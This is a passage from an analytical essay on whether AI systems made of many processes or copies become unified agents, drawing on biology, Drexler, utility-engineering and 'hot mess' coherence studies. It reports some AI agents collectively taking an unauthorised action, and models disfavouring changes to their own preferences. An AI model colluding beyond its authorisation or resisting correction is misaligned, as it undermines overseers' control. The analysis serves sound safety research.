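| Brain with a complete cut | Yes | Apparently, in everyday life | In part: new information may reach only one side | Yes |
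| Honeybee swarm | No, but it has one queen | Yes, when choosing a home | No, most scouts know only one site | Yes, as a colony |
| Language model | No | Depends on the character | Yes, from training | Its learned numbers last, but each job's text usually doesn't |
| A model's assistant character | No | Mostly | It uses the model's | It reappears in new conversations, usually without memories of old ones |

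None of these systems seems to have a central controller. The queen doesn't choose the new home, and the workspace only passes on what other processes put there. Integration without a controller is evidence against the view that a unified agent must have one, but neither Yudkowsky nor Korsgaard holds that view. It is equally evidence against the view that a system with many parts can't be a unified agent. It therefore doesn't settle by itself whether general intelligence needs a unified agent or can arise from composed processes.

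Human brains and language models are both broadly competent, and both seem to have a pool of information that many of their processes can use. The swarm's competence is very narrow, and most of its scouts never learn what the others have seen. This modestly supports the claim that general intelligence needs something like one store of knowledge. But these are only two broad systems, and they aren't independent examples, because language models learned from text that people wrote. The case that general intelligence also needs one lasting set of goals is weaker, because a language model can use the same broad knowledge for characters who want quite different things.

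## Whether composed systems turn into single agents

Even if many limited processes can together reach general intelligence, competition, training or bargaining might then turn them into a unified agent. A language model that has no lasting goals today, for example, may still be on the way to acquiring them. Such a change has happened in biology, where single cells that lived and reproduced on their own gave rise to animals.

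### How cells became animals

In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry noticed that in several major changes in the history of life, things that could once reproduce alone came to reproduce only as parts of something larger. A liver cell can divide, for example, but its genes reach the next generation only if the whole animal has offspring.

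Selfish cells would seem to prevent a group of cells from becoming a single agent. Suppose a tenth of the cells in a simple animal divide once more than the others as the animal grows, and do none of the swimming. Their share rises from 10% to 18%. If the animal reproduces by breaking off large random clumps of cells, their share reaches 47% in the third generation, and soon too few cells are left to swim.

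Most animals avoid this by starting from a single cell, the fertilised egg. An animal that grows from a selfish cell can't swim and leaves no offspring. One that grows from a cooperative cell has only cooperative cells, apart from new mutations. Many animals also set aside the cells that will become eggs and sperm early in life, so a skin cell has no descendants in the next generation however fast it multiplies. Some cells multiply anyway and can cause cancer, but the body's defences usually kill them early. Honeybee workers similarly eat most of the eggs that other workers lay.

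Cooperation doesn't always turn separate organisms into a single one. The cells of one slime mould live alone in the soil until food runs out, then gather into a small slug. About a fifth of them die to form a stalk, which lifts the others up as spores. Since the cells come from the surrounding soil, they may be unrelated, and some strains cheat by contributing less to the stalk. These slime moulds have been separating and regrouping for a very long time without becoming permanent animals.

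| Condition | Cells in an animal | People in a company | Copies of one language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parts reproduce only through the whole | Yes | No, they have families and can change jobs | The copies don't reproduce, since people or programs start them |
| The parts have one origin | Yes, one egg | No | Yes, one set of learned numbers |
| Something limits competition between the parts | Yes | In part, through contracts and audits | There is little to limit unless their instructions conflict |
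| Selection acts on wholes | Yes | Weakly, because firms don't inherit enough from one another | Mostly on versions of the model, not on teams of copies |

Copies of a model have a more uniform origin than the staff of any company, but a common origin isn't enough to make them a single agent. Identical twins have the same genes and may still compete for the same job. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's conditions explain why parts with interests of their own would stop competing, but not how the parts come to share information and act on it together, which an agent also needs.

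The last row of the table could change quickly. In 2012, William Ratcliff and colleagues reported growing single-celled yeast in flasks and repeatedly keeping only the cells that sank fastest. Within two months, the yeast had evolved into clusters whose cells stayed attached after dividing. A developer could likewise score whole teams of copies and keep the training changes that improved the team's result. This selection would favour copies that worked well together, though they could work well together without the team having any goal beyond its task.

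### What training selects for

An animal that can't keep itself alive leaves no descendants, so evolution built every animal ability around survival and reproduction. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, argues that this history has misled people about AI. Developers adjust a model's parameters to improve its performance on tasks, which is measured without regard to whether the model keeps running. A half-trained model's mistakes also guide further adjustments, whereas an animal that dies before reproducing passes nothing on to later animals. Developers can also adopt one another's designs, but bats had to evolve wings separately from birds.

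Drexler concludes that AI systems have "responsive agency" by default, meaning they apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task or role. He accepts that they will need lasting knowledge for complex work but thinks they won't need a lasting self, because machines can pool what they learn without any of them having a drive to preserve itself.

Drexler compares AI systems to domestic animals, which people bred for usefulness at the expense of their ability to survive in the wild. He worries about systems that become very good at pleasing people in ways that harm them. But the comparison also suggests a reply to his title. Farmers bred sheepdogs for their work, and a good sheepdog will try to herd children when there are no sheep. Breeders developed this drive from the urge to chase that dogs inherited from wolves. Drexler acknowledges that language models also inherit patterns, since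 they learn from text by people who wanted to survive and gain power. He thinks these patterns depend on context and are easier to change than an animal's drives. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, similarly distinguishes the fixed drives of evolved creatures from the narrow, context-dependent targets of programs.

In a note, Drexler lists several ways in which AI systems could still come to pursue goals or protect themselves, including trial-and-error learning, imitation of people, designs that maintain a goal, and economic pressure on AI and companies. He calls the result "contingent agency" because it depends on choices that people could make differently. But developers already train models by trial and error and on human writing. His argument is therefore stronger as evidence that intelligence doesn't require lasting goals than as a prediction that today's developers will avoid producing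 them.

Training on long tasks may be the most likely way to produce single agents. Suppose a developer trains a model on software projects that each last a month. A project fails if the model loses track of its aim after an interruption, and succeeds if the model leaves itself notes, makes backups and returns to the job. The developer rewards only finished software, but training also strengthens whatever led the model to persist, because persistence helped it finish. This fits Soares's argument in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. If Gwern is right that agents outperform tools, developers have a reason to pay for such training.

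This training strengthens a system's tendency to persist until the project ends. Drexler notes that a system trained to win a game isn't trained to want to play it often, or at all. If every project ends when the developer scores it, the training neither favours nor penalises goals that extend beyond the project. Such a goal could still arise by accident, because a system that aims to finish the project and one that aims to keep its software running forever may behave identically until the project ends. If customers want an assistant that looks after their business for years, developers will have to train for goals that last for years.

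### Consistent preferences and inconsistent mistakes

Two groups of researchers have measured how coherent models are, and their results seem to conflict. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to choose one of each pair. The researchers repeated the questions with the options in both orders, then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. Because answers varied, they gave each outcome an average utility, $\mu_x$ for outcome $x$, and a variance, $\sigma_x^2$. How clearly a model prefers $x$ to $y$ then depends on

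$$d=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The chance that the model chooses $x$ is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of $d$. It is 50% when $d$ is 0 and approaches 100% as $d$ grows. For example, if the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, $d$ is 1 and the model should choose $x$ 84% of the time.

If a model answered at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle like the council's over its bridge designs. In the largest models, fewer than 1% formed cycles. Fitted utilities also predicted choices more accurately in larger models, and those models came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

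The answers came from separate runs, so a model couldn't stay consistent by looking back at its earlier choices. The consistency came from the learned weights, which all copies of a model share. Different models' utilities also grew more alike as the models became more capable, perhaps because developers train them on much of the same text. If so, even a team of models from rival companies might disagree less than Drexler hopes.

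A consistent ranking shows only that a model's stated preferences are stable. A restaurant guide can also rank 500 restaurants without contradiction, and it has no desires. To show that the model acts on its stated preferences, researchers would have to find that the same utilities predict its choices in varied situations where its actions have consequences. The stated preferences also depend on how the questions are worded. From GPT-4o's answers, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. When a critic made the meaning of such questions more explicit, GPT-4o's preferences between groups of people became much weaker.

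Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave lower rankings to futures in which their own preferences, especially their strongest ones, had been reversed. This bears directly on whether goals last, though the researchers add that it doesn't show that present models resist such changes.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured coherence in mistakes. They asked models the same question many times and divided the error into two parts:

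$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from their average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the total error that comes from variance.

| Clock | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 minutes fast | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 2 or 14 minutes fast, equally often | 64 | 36 | 100 | 36% |
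| 10 minutes slow or 10 minutes fast, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 2 minutes slow or 4 minutes fast, equally often | 1 | 9 | 10 | 90% |

The last clock is by far the most accurate, but it is more incoherent than the first two. Similarly, a model can improve a lot while its remaining mistakes become less systematic.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, usually with at least 30 attempts at each task. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or, in the software repairs, with the number of actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared the shorter half of the attempts at each question with the longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate but more incoherent.

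Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions, while on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, meaning that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

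Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their paper uses "incoherence" in a technical sense, by which a model that always gives the same foolish answer is perfectly coherent. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critic writing as RobertM objected that this invites confusion with the ordinary sense of the word. One of the researchers agreed in a comment that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and the revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

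*Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* explains the longer attempts differently. For some questions, a long argument may be able to make more answers plausible than a short one can. If so, the difference between the two halves comes from the questions and tells us little about the models. *The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that the measure combines kinds of failure with different causes.

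Hägele and colleagues mention a limit that matters more for lasting goals. They believe developers had trained the models towards roughly the right targets for these tasks. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they expect consistent errors to dominate as models improve. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the case that worries Soares, in which training on long tasks leaves a system with an aim that nobody intended.

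The two studies measure different things, so both could be right about the same model. A model could have consistent preferences and still fail for a different reason each time. Neither study tests whether a model keeps returning to the same goal over weeks despite obstacles, which would be better evidence of a unified agent.

Combining copies can make a system more coherent by the second measure. When Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of up to 32 answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and the bias stayed the same. If variance makes up 90% of a single copy's error, it makes up only 22% for a group of 32. The group is more consistent than its members, including when it is wrong. This works for answers because a program can collect them before anyone uses them, but actions in the world often can't be repeated and averaged.

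Greater ability doesn't always bring greater coherence in the ordinary sense either. The paper also reports a survey in which one group of people ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were generally ranked as less coherent. A comment on RobertM's critique gives the example of Google, which is more capable than when it had ten employees but probably less coherent. Another comment points out that becoming more coherent takes effort that could go towards one's goals. Committees may gain by merging, as Wentworth and Lorell argued, but a group that is already succeeding may gain too little to justify the effort.

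### A few models and very many copies

In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023), the researcher Matthew Barnett argues that Drexler's 2019 model left out foundation models, the large general models that developers train once and then adapt to many tasks. He had understood Drexler to expect that developers would train a separate program from scratch for each task.

He used invented costs to show why this matters. In his example, automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion plus $1 billion for each task it is adapted to. The first task costs the same either way, but a hundred tasks cost $100 trillion from scratch and only about $1.1 trillion with the general model. Automation could then spread quickly from almost nothing to almost everything. Only a few firms could afford to build the best general models, and a fault in one of those models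 could reappear in every model adapted from it.

Barnett still expected some specialisation, because smaller models cost less to run. A company might want the most general model available as its chief executive but a much cheaper one for translation. He also credited Drexler with predicting millions of AIs instead of one huge system that acts as a unit.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the opposite had happened, since the copies of GPT-4 had the same memories and mostly the same values, with no factions and little division into modules. He said that people who feared a single powerful AI had always expected it to copy itself, so the number of copies proved nothing. He expected developers to add tools and continual learning, and thought the systems' goals would come increasingly from training and less from users' instructions.

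Barnett answered that a copy's values depended partly on its instructions. He said that GPT-4 performed bounded tasks, as Drexler's services would, and that nobody had yet seen groups of its copies coordinate, so it was too early to rule out factions among them. He added that human assistants also have general abilities but still work in an economy of specialised jobs.

Kokotajlo and Barnett disagreed partly because they used "unified" differently. Kokotajlo meant shared knowledge and values, while Barnett meant parts that act together as a brain's do. Kokotajlo has the stronger case on knowledge. As of 2026, a few companies supply general models, and customers run many copies of them, with tools, for jobs that Drexler had assigned to separate services. His case on values is weaker than it looks, because copies that have learned the same values can still work against each other, as when one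 bargains for a buyer and another for a seller.

The number of copies of AI systems may soon be enormous. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that effective computing power, which accounts for better hardware, higher spending and more efficient methods, grows about tenfold a year. If that continued for a decade, then for each copy they run today, developers could run more copies than there are people on Earth. The paper, written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, stresses how uncertain such forecasts are. It informally describes artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system more capable than large organisations of people. Large collectives of AI agents are one of its four possible routes to ASI, along with larger models, new methods and AI that improves AI.

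Coordination on that scale could create an agent that nobody designed. If a collective kept shared records, adopted a plan and acted on both, it would meet List and Pettit's three conditions for a group agent, even if each member did only bounded tasks. But many copies that only sent one another results, without a shared plan, would not meet the conditions, however capable they were together.

### One agent, many agents or a process

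Since Barnett wrote, groups of copies have coordinated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in one unauthorised action in July 2026.

This could have been the work of many agents, each of which found that joining helped with its own task, or of one group agent whose members served its plan. It could also have been a process in Critch's sense, which kept going because each copy responded to what the others were doing. The number of participants fits all three accounts, but the accounts predict different things.

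| Account | If the action stopped serving the group's aim but still helped some members | If new copies replaced half of the participants |
|---|---|---|
| Many agents | Those members would carry on | The new copies would join if it helped with their own tasks |
| One group agent | The group would change course, even at a cost to those members | The new copies would take over the vacant roles in the plan |
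| A process | It would continue as long as enough copies responded to one another | The new copies would join if enough others were active |

About 500 agents did not take part, which counts against the view that copies of a model automatically act as one. The group could still be an agent, since a company can act while many of its employees ignore the plan.

Researchers could learn more by repeating a similar situation in a sealed simulation with a harmless task. If each of 1,200 copies decided independently, with a 58% chance of joining, between about 665 and 735 would join in 95% of the runs. If copies joined because others had, a few early decisions could determine whether hardly any joined or nearly all did. Such wide variation between runs would show that the copies influenced one another, but they would do so whether they formed a group agent or a process. To distinguish the two, researchers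 would have to change what the action achieved and see whether the group as a whole adjusted, as in the test from *Discovering Agents*.

The researchers could then stop every copy and start new ones the next day. If the new copies resumed the old plan only after finding the group's records, the goal would have survived in those records, much as a company's goals survive in its files. If they resumed it without records, the goal might be in the model's learned numbers, or the same situation might have led them to the same idea again. The researchers would have to repeat the test in a different situation to find out. If the new copies read the records and did not resume the plan, the group had been at most a temporary agent, like the town's chain of offices, which has no reason to continue once the bridge is open.
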